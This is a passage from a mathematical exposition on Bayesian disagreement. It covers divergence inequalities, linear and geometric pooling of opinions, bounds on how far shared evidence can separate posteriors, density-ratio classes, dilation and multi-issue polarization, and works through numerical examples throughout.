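The data-processing inequality, which gave the short proof of Pinsker's inequality, follows from the same algebra. When a process merges two values of θ, the merged ratio (p₁ + p₂)/(q₁ + q₂) is a weighted average of the separate ratios, so the merged value contributes no more to the divergence than the two values did separately. A deterministic process only merges values. A random process first attaches an output x to each θ, which leaves the divergence unchanged because P and Q use the same probabilities of x given θ. It then drops θ and keeps only x, which is another merger.

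Gerchinovitz and colleagues argue in the other direction, deriving joint convexity from data processing. They add a label that records which component an outcome came from. For Ruth and Sam, the label is whether the patient has been abroad. Both doctors give the label the same probabilities, so the divergence between their joint beliefs about the label and the infection is the average of 0.226 and 0.193. Deleting the label leaves each doctor with a mixture. Since deletion is a form of processing, it cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most that average.

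Ruth and Sam agree about the infection, so by the chain rule the whole 0.210 comes from their different beliefs about the patient's travels given the infection. If a test finds bacteria, Ruth's probability that the patient has been abroad rises to 9/11, or 0.82, and Sam's to 6/11, or 0.55. If it finds a virus, the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.44. The average divergence over the two results, weighted by their probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, is 0.210.

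The same inequality applies to predictions. A shared likelihood randomly turns a parameter into an observation, so the divergence between two people's predictive distributions is never larger than the divergence between their posteriors. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this for every order of Rényi divergence, including KL. After Ann and Bob see one head, the KL divergence of Ann's posterior from Bob's is 0.152, and the KL divergence of her prediction for the next toss from his is 0.022. The total variation between their beliefs is 0.238 for the coin's bias and 0.103 for the next toss.

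Close posteriors therefore guarantee close predictions, but the converse is false. Carl's and Dana's beliefs about the coin's bias do not overlap, yet they make the same prediction for one toss. The total variation between their predictions is 1/8 for two tosses and about 0.99 for a hundred. It cannot fall as the sequence gets longer, because dropping the later tosses is a form of processing, which cannot increase total variation. It also cannot exceed the total variation between their beliefs, which is 1.

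All of this requires both learners to use the same likelihood. If Ann and Bob were both certain that the coin's bias is 3/4 but still disagreed, as before, about whether the witness tells the truth, Ann would give a report of heads a probability of 0.75 and Bob would give it 0.35. The total variation between their predictions would be 0.4, even though their beliefs about the coin would be identical.

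### Convexity and the order of a Rényi divergence

Rényi divergences satisfy the data-processing inequality at every order, but they are not all jointly convex. Van Erven and Harremoës give the full picture:

| Property | Orders at which it holds |
|---|---|
| Jointly convex | 0 to 1 |
| Convex in the second argument, with the first fixed | all |
| Convex in the first argument, with the second fixed | 0 to 1 |
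| Jointly quasi-convex | all |

The drug example shows that above order 1, a compromise can be further from B than the two opinions are on average. The order-2 divergence from B's 1% is 0.598 for A and 4.395 for the enthusiast, an average of 2.496, but it is 3.229 for their 50% compromise. In KL divergence, the compromise was closer to B than the two opinions were on average.

Above order 1, the logarithm in a Rényi divergence can break joint convexity. The sum Σ p^α q^(1 − α) inside the logarithm is jointly convex, by the same proof as before with f(t) = t^α. But the logarithm flattens as its argument grows, so it shrinks the enthusiast's large value more than the compromise's, and the average of the logarithms can fall below the logarithm for the mixture. Below order 1, the sum is jointly concave, so its logarithm is too, and the negative factor 1/(α − 1) makes the whole expression jointly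 convex.

At every order, the Rényi divergence from p to a mixture of beliefs is at most the weighted average of the divergences from p to each belief in the mixture. This is easiest to show at order infinity, where the divergence is the largest value of log p − log q. With p fixed, −log q is convex in q, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.

Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity because it requires only that the mixture's divergence be no larger than the largest one mixed. It holds at every order because the logarithm changes the sizes of divergences but not their order from smallest to largest. The compromise's divergence of 3.229 is above the average but below the enthusiast's 4.395.

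### Evidence changes the weights

Suppose that Eve's prior about the coin is an equal mixture of Ann's and Bob's, which gives probabilities of 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 to the biases 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Her posterior after a toss is also a mixture of Ann's and Bob's posteriors, but with different weights. In general, if a prior is Σ wᵢ πᵢ, the posterior after evidence x is Σ wᵢ′ πᵢ(θ given x), with

wᵢ′ = wᵢ pᵢ(x) / Σ wⱼ pⱼ(x)

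where pᵢ(x) is the probability that component i gave to the evidence in advance. Ann gave heads 7/16 and Bob gave it 9/16. After heads, Eve's weights are therefore 7/16 on Ann's posterior and 9/16 on Bob's, and her probabilities are 3/16, 1/4 and 9/16. Statisticians who average several models do the same thing. As Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, describe it, Bayesian model averaging weights each model's result by the model's posterior probability.

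Bayes' rule is therefore not linear in the prior, since keeping the old weights of 1/2 would give Eve the wrong posterior. Joint convexity applies to priors with the prior weights and to posteriors with the posterior weights, but averaging the posterior distances with the prior weights need not give an upper bound on the distance between the mixed posteriors.

Ruth and Sam have another patient, who may have an infection or an allergy. Both give an allergy a probability of 1/2, and if it is an infection, Ruth gives bacteria 0.9 and Sam 0.6. Their KL divergence is 0.226 within infections and zero within allergies, so over the whole diagnosis it is half of 0.226, or 0.113. The patient then develops a fever, which both doctors consider ten times as likely with either kind of infection as with an allergy. The fever doesn't change either doctor's relative odds of bacteria and viruses, so their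 divergence within infections is still 0.226. But both now give infection a probability of 10/11, so the divergence over the whole diagnosis rises to 0.206.

Quasi-convexity still applies after the evidence because its bound doesn't depend on the weights. The largest divergence among the components is 0.226, so the divergence over the whole diagnosis is at most 0.226, however strongly the fever points to infection. Any upper limit that holds for every component after the evidence also holds for the mixture, so there is no need to work out the new weights.

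Joint quasi-convexity requires both mixtures to have the same weights. Ruth and Sam gave the fever the same probability under each diagnosis, so their weights stayed equal. But two people who start with equal weights can end with different ones if their corresponding components gave the evidence different probabilities. In that case, we can compare every component of one mixture with every component of the other. If P has weights wᵢ and Q has weights vⱼ, we can treat both as mixtures over all the pairs (i, j), with weight wᵢ × vⱼ on each pair. The weights then match, so D(P||Q) is at most the largest of the divergences D(Pᵢ||Qⱼ).

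This gives a simple way to find the widest disagreement in a whole set of priors. Suppose a panel's members may hold any mixture of Ann's prior, Bob's prior and the prior of Fay, who gives the three biases probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The possible priors form a triangle with Ann, Bob and Fay at its corners. The triangle is a convex set, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. After any evidence, the possible posteriors form another triangle, with the posteriors of Ann, Bob and Fay at its corners. The widest separation in either triangle is between two of its corners.

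| First and second corner | KL before the toss | KL after heads | Total variation before | Total variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Bob | 0.173 | 0.152 | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| Bob, Ann | 0.173 | 0.134 | 0.250 | 0.238 |
| Ann, Fay | 0.173 | 0.134 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| Fay, Ann | 0.173 | 0.126 | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| Bob, Fay | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| Fay, Bob | 0.173 | 0.204 | 0.250 | 0.292 |

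After one head, no two people on this panel can have a KL divergence above 0.204 or a total variation above 0.292. Six comparisons among the three corners establish this for the infinitely many possible pairs. After more tosses, we only need to update the corners and compare them again. The method requires a shared likelihood, and the evidence must have positive probability under each corner. It works for every f-divergence and every Rényi divergence.

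The log-ratio range is also largest between two corners. It is not jointly quasi-convex in general, but it is quasi-convex in each argument when the other is fixed, and that is enough. For a fixed Q the furthest P is a corner, and for that P the furthest Q is a corner. The range is log 4 for every pair among Ann, Bob and Fay. Shared evidence does not change the range, so it will never exceed log 4 for any two people on the panel who see the same evidence.

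### When two people use different weights

If two people mix related components with different weights, comparing all the pairs can give a very loose bound or an infinite one. KL divergence has a better one:

D(Σ wᵢPᵢ || Σ vᵢQᵢ) ≤ D(w||v) + Σ wᵢ D(Pᵢ||Qᵢ)

By the chain rule, the right side is the divergence between the two people's joint beliefs about the label and θ. By the data-processing inequality, deleting the label cannot increase this divergence, so the inequality holds.

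Suppose that Sam had initially put the probability of infection at 3/4 and Ruth at 1/2. The weights contribute 0.144 and the opinions about infections contribute 0.113, for a total of 0.257. After the fever, Ruth's probability of infection is 10/11 and Sam's is 30/31. The weights now contribute 0.037 and the opinions about infections contribute 0.206, for a total of 0.243. The fever has nearly settled whether the patient has an infection, but it has made the doctors' disagreement about the kind of infection matter more.

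The bound is exact in this example because anyone who knows the diagnosis also knows the label. It is far from exact in the traveller example. If Sam had given the patient a 1/4 chance of having been abroad, the bound would be 0.353, but the doctors' probabilities of bacteria would be 0.55 and 0.525, a divergence of only about 0.001. A bound of the same form holds for total variation, with TV(w, v) in place of D(w||v) and total variations in place of the other KL divergences.

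A useful special case concerns someone who gives a little weight to another person's view. Let Q = εP + (1 − ε)R, where R is any distribution. If we treat P as a mixture with all of its weight on P, the bound becomes

D(P||Q) ≤ log(1/ε)

The limit, ln(1/ε), also has a direct proof. Q gives every value of θ at least ε times the probability that P gives it, so the ratio P/Q never exceeds 1/ε. The limit therefore holds for Rényi divergence of every order, including infinity. It is 4.6 when ε is 1% and 13.8 when ε is one in a million.

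Melbourne gives a tighter bound for KL divergence, log(1/ε) times the total variation between P and R. If A and B settle on the average of their 10% and 1% estimates for the drug, A's divergence from the compromise is 0.016. The simple bound is log 2, or 0.693, and Melbourne's is 0.062.

If N people average their opinions with equal weight, each person's KL divergence from the average is at most log N, even if their divergences from each other are infinite. For example, ten people who are each certain of a different theory are all log 10, or about 2.30, from the average. Gerchinovitz and colleagues cover unequal weights and other f-divergences. For χ², the limit is 1/w − 1, where w is the smallest weight.

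Bayes' rule changes the weight ε to ε × p_P(x)/p_Q(x), where p_P(x) and p_Q(x) are the probabilities of the evidence x under P and Q. Suppose Dana gives a fair coin a probability of 1% instead of zero, and splits the rest equally between the biases 1/4 and 3/4. The KL divergence of Carl's belief from hers is then log 100, or about 4.6, instead of infinity. After 100 tosses with 52 heads, her probability for the fair coin is above 99.9%, and the divergence is below 0.001. If she saw ten heads in a row instead, her probability would fall from 1% to 0.035%, and the divergence would rise to about 8.0.

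### Linear and geometric averages

So far, mixing has meant taking an ordinary weighted average, known as the linear pool in the literature on combining experts' opinions. The main alternative, the geometric or log-linear pool, multiplies the opinions together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, this means averaging the log odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this as averaging the experts' evidence, since Bayes' rule adds the log of a likelihood ratio to the log odds.

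Geometric and linear pooling can give very different answers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) considers one expert who gives an event a probability of 0.001 and another who gives it 0.5. With equal weights, the geometric pool is about 0.03 and the linear pool is about 0.25.

The linear and geometric pools are each the best compromise under one direction of KL divergence. By the compensation equality, the linear pool is the distribution M that minimises the weighted average of D(Pᵢ||M). Balsubramani (2026) notes in *Information from coincidences* that the geometric pool is the unique minimiser of the weighted average of D(M||Pᵢ), which averages the log-ratio under M instead of under each expert's Pᵢ.

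They also differ in how they interact with Bayes' rule. A committee that sees new evidence can average its members' priors and update the result, or it can let each member update and average the posteriors. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if both procedures always give the same answer. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits the condition to Madansky. For Ann and Bob after one head, with equal weights:

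| Procedure | Bias 1/4 | Bias 1/2 | Bias 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, then update | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.563 |
| Update, then linear pool | 0.198 | 0.254 | 0.548 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.185 | 0.261 | 0.554 |

The linear pool fails because it keeps the weights at 1/2 when Bayes' rule would change them to 7/16 and 9/16. The geometric pool succeeds because everyone multiplies by the same likelihood. If the weights add up to 1, the powers of the likelihood multiply to the likelihood itself, which is also what updating the pooled prior multiplies by. Evidence that only rules out some hypotheses is a simpler case, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) points out. Its likelihoods are all 0 or 1, so geometric pooling gives the same result before or after updating, even if the weights do not add up to 1.

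Conversely, Koliander and colleagues state that the geometric pool is the only externally Bayesian rule in which the pooled probability of each θ, before the final rescaling, depends only on the experts' probabilities for that θ.

Geometric pooling also removes the problem in the fever example for the log-ratio range. When two people each pool several opinions geometrically with the same weights, the log-ratio between their pools is the weighted average of the original log-ratios plus a constant. Its range is therefore at most the weighted average of the original ranges. Shared evidence changes neither the ranges nor the weights, so the same bound holds however much evidence arrives.

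The geometric pool has its own drawbacks. If one expert gives a hypothesis probability zero, so does the pool, whatever the others think. Carl's and Dana's beliefs about the coin have no geometric pool, because every bias has probability zero for one of them. The geometric pool can also depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. For Ann's and Bob's priors, it gives a bias of 1/2 or more probability 0.631. If they add their probabilities for 1/2 and 3/4 before pooling, the result is 0.634. The linear pool gives 0.625 either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula can both commute with updating and avoid this inconsistency. Koliander and colleagues state the one exception, a dictatorship, which copies one expert and ignores the rest.

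Researchers disagree about how serious these failures are. According to the same 2022 work on expert elicitation, Dennis Lindley, and also Christian Genest and James Zidek, objected that a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and so need not behave like one. This objection has some force if a committee wants a one-off summary, but less if it will later update that summary, because the result would then depend on whether the committee pooled its members' beliefs before or after the data came in.

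The case for the geometric pool also depends on the experts having the same evidence. Suppose two experts start with even odds on a hypothesis, and each privately sees independent evidence that favours it by 3 to 1. Someone who saw both pieces of evidence would reach odds of 9 to 1, but the geometric pool gives 3 to 1 because it averages the evidence instead of adding it. Koliander and colleagues show that the right rule in this case is multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the posteriors together and divides out the extra copies of the common prior.

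## How far one shared observation can push two posteriors apart

Agents A and B give a new drug a 10% and a 1% chance of working, respectively. A trial then produces a result that both agree has probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.02 if it does not. A's probability rises to 0.06/0.078, about 77%, and B's to 0.006/0.0258, about 23%. The gap between them grows from nine percentage points to 54, although they saw the same result and interpreted it in the same way. The KL divergence of A's belief from B's rises from 0.144 to 0.643.

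Almost no other evidence could have put the two learners' posteriors further apart in total variation, because shared evidence can change the ratio between their beliefs in only one way.

### The ratio between two beliefs

As with Ann and Bob's coin toss, a shared likelihood cancels when we divide one posterior by the other. If evidence x turns the priors P and Q into the posteriors P′ and Q′, then

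P′(θ)/Q′(θ) = [p_Q(x)/p_P(x)] × P(θ)/Q(θ)

The factor in square brackets does not depend on θ, so the evidence multiplies the ratio of A's belief to B's by the same constant at every θ. For the drug the constant is 0.0258/0.078 = 0.331. The ratio falls from 10 to 3.31 for the hypothesis that the drug works, and from 0.909 to 0.301 for the hypothesis that it does not.

The evidence adds the same number to log(P/Q) at every θ, so the log-ratio range h stays the same. For A and B it is still log 11, about 2.398. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) shows that this holds for any strictly positive likelihood, with or without limits on the strength of the evidence. If the likelihood is zero at some values of θ, those values drop out, and h can shrink if an extreme ratio is lost, but it cannot grow.

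A shared observation can increase KL divergence and total variation, because both are averages over θ and the evidence changes the weights. Before the trial, A and B disagreed by a factor of ten about a possibility that both thought unlikely, so the disagreement added little to either measure. The trial made that possibility more plausible, which gave the disagreement more weight.

### The largest total variation and KL divergence

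A limit on h limits total variation. For any event S, P(S)/Q(S) is a weighted average of the ratios P(θ)/Q(θ) inside S, so it is at most the largest ratio over all θ. Similarly, P(not S)/Q(not S) is at least the smallest ratio. Dividing the first by the second shows that the agents' odds on S differ by a factor of at most e^h, so their log odds differ by at most h.

A fixed gap in log odds produces the largest gap in probability when it straddles even odds, with one agent at h/2 and the other at −h/2. Their probabilities are then e^(h/2)/(e^(h/2) + 1) and 1/(e^(h/2) + 1), and the difference gives the limit:

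TV ≤ (e^(h/2) − 1)/(e^(h/2) + 1) = tanh(h/4)

Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures*, proved this bound by a geometric argument and showed that it is sharp. An older bound by Rami Atar and Ofer Zeitouni, h/log 3, gives 2.18 for the drug, which is uninformative because total variation cannot exceed 1. The new bound gives 0.537, which differs from the total variation after the trial only in the sixth decimal place.

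For KL divergence, the neatest limit applies to the sum of the two directions:

D(P||Q) + D(Q||P) = Σ (P(θ) − Q(θ)) × log(P(θ)/Q(θ))

The positive differences P(θ) − Q(θ) add up to the total variation, and so do the sizes of the negative ones. If we replace the logarithm by its largest value where the difference is positive and by its smallest value where it is negative, the sum can only grow, and it becomes h times the total variation:

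D(P||Q) + D(Q||P) ≤ h × TV ≤ h × tanh(h/4)

When the parameter has only two values, there are only two probability ratios, so the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions is exactly h × TV. For the drug, this sum was 0.216 before the trial and 1.287 after it. Cohen and Fausti also note that the KL divergence in either direction is at most h, and prove that every f-divergence goes to zero when h does.

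The table shows how the strength of the evidence affects A and B. The left column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the drug works than if it does not.

| Likelihood ratio | A's probability | B's probability | Total variation | KL, A from B | KL, B from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 10.0% | 1.0% | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 35.7% | 4.8% | 0.309 | 0.464 | 0.277 |
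| 20 | 69.0% | 16.8% | 0.522 | 0.668 | 0.583 |
| 30 (the trial) | 76.9% | 23.3% | 0.537 | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| 900 (two such trials) | 99.0% | 90.1% | 0.089 | 0.071 | 0.143 |

Total variation peaks at a likelihood ratio of 29.8, where A's odds for the drug equal B's odds against it. The KL divergence of A from B peaks at a lower ratio, near 20. After a second, independent trial with the same result, the agents are almost exactly as close as they were at the start, but both are now fairly sure that the drug works. A large gap after one observation may therefore be a stage on the way to agreement. The result that produced this gap was also unlikely, since A had given it a probability of 7.8% and B 2.6%. The gap the agents should expect before the trial, averaged over every possible result, differs from the gap after this one.

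For any two priors on a finite parameter, some possible evidence reaches the limit tanh(h/4). It rules out every value of θ except the two with the largest and smallest ratios, and weights those two so that the agents end up equally far on opposite sides of even odds. Ann and Bob's log-ratio range is log 4, so their limit is (2 − 1)/(2 + 1), or 1/3. One toss that landed heads brought them closer together. Suppose instead a reliable informant had told them the coin was not fair. Ann would then give the biases 1/4 and 3/4 probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and Bob would give them 1/3 and 2/3. Their total variation would rise from 1/4 to the limit of 1/3, and their KL divergence from 0.173 to 0.231.

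### A pair with no limit

The bounds give no useful limit when h is infinite. Suppose two physicists hold normal priors with mean 0 for a quantity θ, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 4. An instrument whose error has variance 1 then reads 20. The physicist with the narrower prior gives the reading a weight of 1/2 and ends with a mean of 10 and a variance of 0.5. The other gives it a weight of 4/5 and ends with a mean of 16 and a variance of 0.8.

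| | Before the reading | After a reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means | 0 | 6 |
| KL, narrow from wide | 0.318 | 22.5 |
| KL, wide from narrow | 0.807 | 36.1 |
| Total variation | 0.32 | above 0.999 |

Two physicists have normal priors for θ with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2, and both see the same reading y, which has normal noise with standard deviation 1. Their posterior means then differ by 0.3y, and the KL divergence of the narrow posterior from the wide one is about 0.056y² + 0.05, which grows without limit as y moves away from zero. This happens because the log of the ratio of the narrow prior to the wide one is log 2 − 3θ²/8, which falls without limit as θ moves away from zero. The priors look close because both put most of their probability near zero, but a reading of 20 moves both posteriors to values that the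 narrow prior had all but excluded.

Cohen and Fausti give the condition that h is finite exactly when the ratio P/Q is bounded above and bounded below by a positive number. This is much stronger than mutual absolute continuity, which the two normal priors satisfy. One sign that the boundedness condition fails is a quantity whose average is finite under one belief and infinite under the other.

Even when h is infinite, an observation can bring two people's beliefs closer together. If the physicists' priors both had variance 1 but had means of 0 and 1, the log-ratio would be 1/2 − θ, which is also unbounded. Yet any reading from this instrument would halve the difference between their means and cut their KL divergence from 0.5 to 0.25. Separating them would take a more unusual kind of evidence. If they learned only that θ was either −49.5 or 50.5, the physicist whose prior mean was 0 would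 be almost certain of the lower value, and the other would be almost certain of the higher.

### Sets of priors with a limited ratio

Statisticians also reached these ratios by studying sets of priors. An analyst who cannot settle on one prior can use several and see how much the conclusions vary. In *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*, DeRobertis and Hartigan (1981) fixed a lower function l(θ) and an upper function u(θ), and admitted every prior that fits between the two after rescaling. They derived the highest and lowest posterior expectations over this set. Such sets are now called density-ratio classes because l and u limit the ratio between a prior's densities at any two points.

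A density ratio class contains the priors that can be rescaled to lie between two functions, l and u. Evidence multiplies l and u by the same likelihood, so the ratio u/l at each θ does not change, and the posteriors are exactly the distributions that can be rescaled to lie between the new functions. In the simplest case, l is a reference prior and u is k times l, so the class contains every prior whose log-ratio to the reference varies by at most log k across θ. For k = 2, whatever the evidence, each member's posterior stays within a total variation distance of about 0.17 of the reference posterior, and any two members' posteriors stay within 1/3 of each other.

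A set defined by total variation does not behave like this. A and B started within 0.09 of each other, and one trial put them 0.54 apart. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) reports that Wasserman proved, in *Invariance Properties of Density Ratio Priors* (1992), that density-ratio classes are the only ones that keep their form both when evidence arrives and when the analyst drops some of the unknowns. Dropping an unknown preserves the form because it only averages ratios together. The 2025 paper measures the size of a posterior class by the area under its upper function divided by the area under its lower one. This number depends on the data if the ratio of the upper function to the lower, u/l, varies with θ, so a class that is tight near its centre and loose in its tails gets a large value after a surprising observation.

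Evidence that rules nothing out cannot reduce h, but a change in the world can. Suppose A and B are tracking a machine that is either working or faulty, with the same 10% and 1% probabilities of a fault, and both know that it switches state with probability 0.1 each night. Because the switching mixes probability between the two states, each night multiplies h by at most 0.8, by a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff that Cohen and Fausti explain and extend. *On the Projective Geometry of Kalman Filter* (Carli and Sepulchre, 2015) shows that the updates used to track changing quantities of this kind never increase h. After ten nights, h is therefore at most 0.26 and total variation at most 0.064, whatever the agents have observed in the meantime.

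### Moving apart about one event

Both agents became more confident in the drug, but A's confidence rose more. Many people would not call this polarization, because the word suggests opinions moving in opposite directions. Nielsen and Stewart therefore define two kinds of polarization. Evidence E polarizes two agents about an event S if the agent with the lower (or equal) probability for S lowers it and the other agent raises it. E polarizes them globally if the total variation distance between their beliefs increases.

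The trial polarized A and B overall, but no shared evidence can polarize them about whether the drug works. If the evidence is likelier when the drug works, both probabilities rise, and if it is less likely, both fall. For opinions to move in opposite directions, the two agents must disagree about which way the evidence points. Nielsen and Stewart prove that, when neither agent is certain about S, this is the exact condition:

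P₁(E given S)/P₁(E given not S) < 1 < P₂(E given S)/P₂(E given not S)

where P₁ belongs to the agent with the lower (or equal) probability. The condition covers any finite amount of evidence, since a string of observations is itself one event.

Two agents who share a likelihood for every θ can still satisfy it, because S may contain several values of θ. In Nielsen and Stewart's election example, the two polling experts give the four candidates these chances of winning, with candidates 1 and 2 in the first party:

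| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Expert 2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Experts 1 and 2 learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their primaries. Expert 1 believes the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, while expert 2 believes the first party has chosen the strongest candidate in the race. The likelihood ratio of this news for a first-party victory is 0.7 for expert 1 and 1.43 for expert 2, so their beliefs move in opposite directions. Ann and Bob's disagreement about the witness had the same effect, because a report of heads favoured the high bias for Ann and the low one for Bob.

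### Moving apart overall

Neither kind of polarization implies the other. Nielsen and Stewart show this by changing expert 1's prior while keeping the news the same. In every row of the next table, the experts end with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 for the first party.

| Priors | Expert 1 on the first party | Expert 2 on the first party | Total variation before | Total variation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
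| As above | 5/12, falls to 1/3 | 7/12, rises to 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expert 1 holds 1/4, 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 | 3/8, falls to 1/3 | 7/12, rises to 2/3 | 7/24 | 1/3 |
| Expert 1 holds 1/24, 5/12, 1/12, 11/24 | 11/24, falls to 1/3 | 7/12, rises to 2/3 | 5/8 | 1/3 |

All three rows show polarization about the first party's chances, but only the middle one shows polarization overall. In the last row, the experts initially disagreed strongly about candidates 2 and 4, and the primaries made those disagreements irrelevant.

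For the converse, Nielsen and Stewart use an example with three possibilities. One agent gives each of them probability 1/3, and the other gives them 4/15, 2/5 and 1/3. The evidence rules out the third possibility. Each agent then multiplies the two remaining probabilities by 3/2, which widens the gaps between the agents by the same factor, so the total variation rises from 1/15 to 1/10. Yet no event becomes more probable for one agent and less probable for the other.

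The rise from 7/24 to 1/3 in the election example is also the largest that any evidence could have caused. Expert 1's probabilities in that row are 1/2, 3/2, 2 and 3/4 times expert 2's, so h is log 4 and the limit is 1/3. The primaries eliminated everyone except the two candidates with the smallest and largest ratios.

Nielsen and Stewart looked for a simple characterisation of overall polarization, like the one for single events, but left it as an open problem. For a finite parameter, some evidence could polarize a given pair of priors exactly when the total variation between them is below tanh(h/4), where h is their log-ratio range. Finding out whether a particular piece of evidence does so still requires calculating the posteriors.

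### Dilation

In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one agent gives a hypothesis G a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9. Both think a certain coin is fair and independent of G. Let S be the event that the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Both agents give S a probability of 1/2. If they see the coin land heads, S is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for S become 0.1 and 0.9. If they see tails, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. Either way, they go from agreeing about S to differing by 0.8.

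This example comes from work on imprecise probabilities, where a set of distributions represents one person's uncertainty. It illustrates dilation, in which the range of probabilities the set gives to an event widens whatever the outcome of an experiment. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is always worth having before a decision. Nielsen and Stewart describe dilation as "like a virulent form of polarization", since it corresponds to two agents whose opinions about an event will move apart whatever they observe.

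The total variation distance between the two agents' joint beliefs about the coin and G is 0.8 both before and after the toss. They already disagreed before the toss, but the disagreement was hidden when looking only at their beliefs about S. Constantinos Goutis made the same point in a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's work, arguing that dilation reveals uncertainty without adding any.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld also show that dilation is easy to produce. With a fair coin and a second coin of suitable bias, one can build a dilating event from any event on which members of the set disagree. For example, let T be the event that the drug works or a biased coin with a 0.47 probability of heads lands heads. A gives T a probability of 0.523 and B gives it 0.475. Now let M be the event that T occurs exactly when a fair coin lands heads. A and B both give M a probability of 1/2, but once they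 see the fair coin land, their probabilities for M move to opposite sides of 1/2. Finding some event on which people polarize is therefore not unusual, and the polarization deserves attention only if they cared about the event beforehand.

Density-ratio classes are immune to dilation. In the class with limit k around a reference prior, the highest odds that any member gives to an event are k times the reference odds, and the lowest are the reference odds divided by k. This remains true after any evidence, so the range of log odds always has width 2 log k. Evidence can shift the range but cannot widen it to contain the old one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that among sets of priors that surround the uniform distribution on an interval and treat all parts of the interval alike, only density-ratio classes are immune. They describe dilation as depending on the set's shape rather than its size.

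### Several issues at once

Political polarization usually spans many issues, each with a direction, such as from liberal to conservative. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, asks which forms of polarization are possible for two agents who share a likelihood. One agent, Lea, leans towards the low end of every issue, and the other, Hal, leans towards the high end. They polarize if shared evidence moves Lea's beliefs further down and Hal's further up.

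Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proved in 2013 that, on a single issue with finitely many ordered positions, no shared evidence can polarize two Bayesians in the sense of stochastic dominance. For that to happen, Lea's probability that the truth lies above a threshold would have to fall or stay the same for every threshold, while Hal's would have to rise or stay the same. The means of their beliefs can still move in opposite directions.

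One observation can polarize two learners on two issues at once. Suppose economic policy and immigration policy each have a low and a high position, and Lea and Hal are unsure which combination is best. Lea gives probability 3/8 to low on both, 1/8 to high on both, and 1/4 to each mixed combination. Hal swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. They then learn only that the best position is the same on both issues. Lea's probability for the low position rises from 5/8 to 3/4 on each issue, and Hal's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. The total variation distance between their beliefs doubles from 1/4 to 1/2, which is again the limit tanh(h/4), since h is log 9.

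Danenberg compares three ways of saying that one person's beliefs are higher than another's, from least to most demanding:

| Hal's beliefs are higher than Lea's if he gives more probability to | Polarization after one signal | Polarization after endless signals |
|---|---|---|
| each issue being high, taken separately (coordinatewise order) | possible | possible |
| any group of issues all being high together (upper orthant order) | possible | impossible |
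| every event that stays true when positions move up, such as "at least one issue is high" (stochastic dominance) | impossible | impossible |

By Bayes' rule, an agent's probability for θ rises exactly when the likelihood at θ is greater than the probability the agent gave the evidence in advance. Suppose a signal is certain to appear if both issues are low, has probability 1/2 if both are high, and never appears otherwise. Lea gives 0.8 to low on both, 0.1 to high on both and 0.05 to each mixed combination. Hal gives 0.05 to low on both, 0.35 to high on both and 0.3 to each mixed combination.

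| Event | Lea before | Lea after | Hal before | Hal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given issue is high | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Both issues are high | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| At least one issue is high | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.78 |

Lea expected the signal with probability 0.85 and Hal with probability 0.225. The signal has likelihood 1/2 under "both high", which lies between these numbers, so it lowers Lea's probability for that combination and raises Hal's. It has likelihood 1 under "both low", which is above both numbers, so both agents raise their probability for that combination, and Hal becomes less confident that at least one issue is high.

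Polarization by stochastic dominance would require Hal to gain confidence in "both high" and Lea to gain confidence in "both low". If the likelihood of "both high" lies between the two agents' expectations, the agent with the lower expectation gains confidence in it. The same agent would also have to gain confidence in "both low", so the two requirements conflict unless neither agent's probabilities for these combinations change. Danenberg repeats the argument for larger and larger events to show that no other probabilities can change either.

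After infinitely many signals from one source, each agent's posterior is their prior conditioned on the set of combinations that the signals cannot distinguish from the truth. A single signal revealing only that set would have the same effect. Combinations in the set gain probability for both agents, and all others fall to zero for both. The agents therefore cannot move in opposite directions on the combination "both high", which rules out the upper orthant order. If the signals can distinguish every combination, both agents converge to the truth and no polarization lasts.

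Danenberg also identifies which information can cause lasting polarization on two issues. The information must leave both extremes possible on each issue, but rule out some combinations that contain each extreme. It must not point clearly towards low or high overall, and it must not pair high positions on one issue with low positions on the other. With two positions per issue, only the news that the positions on the two issues match meets these conditions. With more positions, other news also works, including news that rules out only the two most extreme combinations. The theorem covers two issues, and its extension to more is a conjecture.

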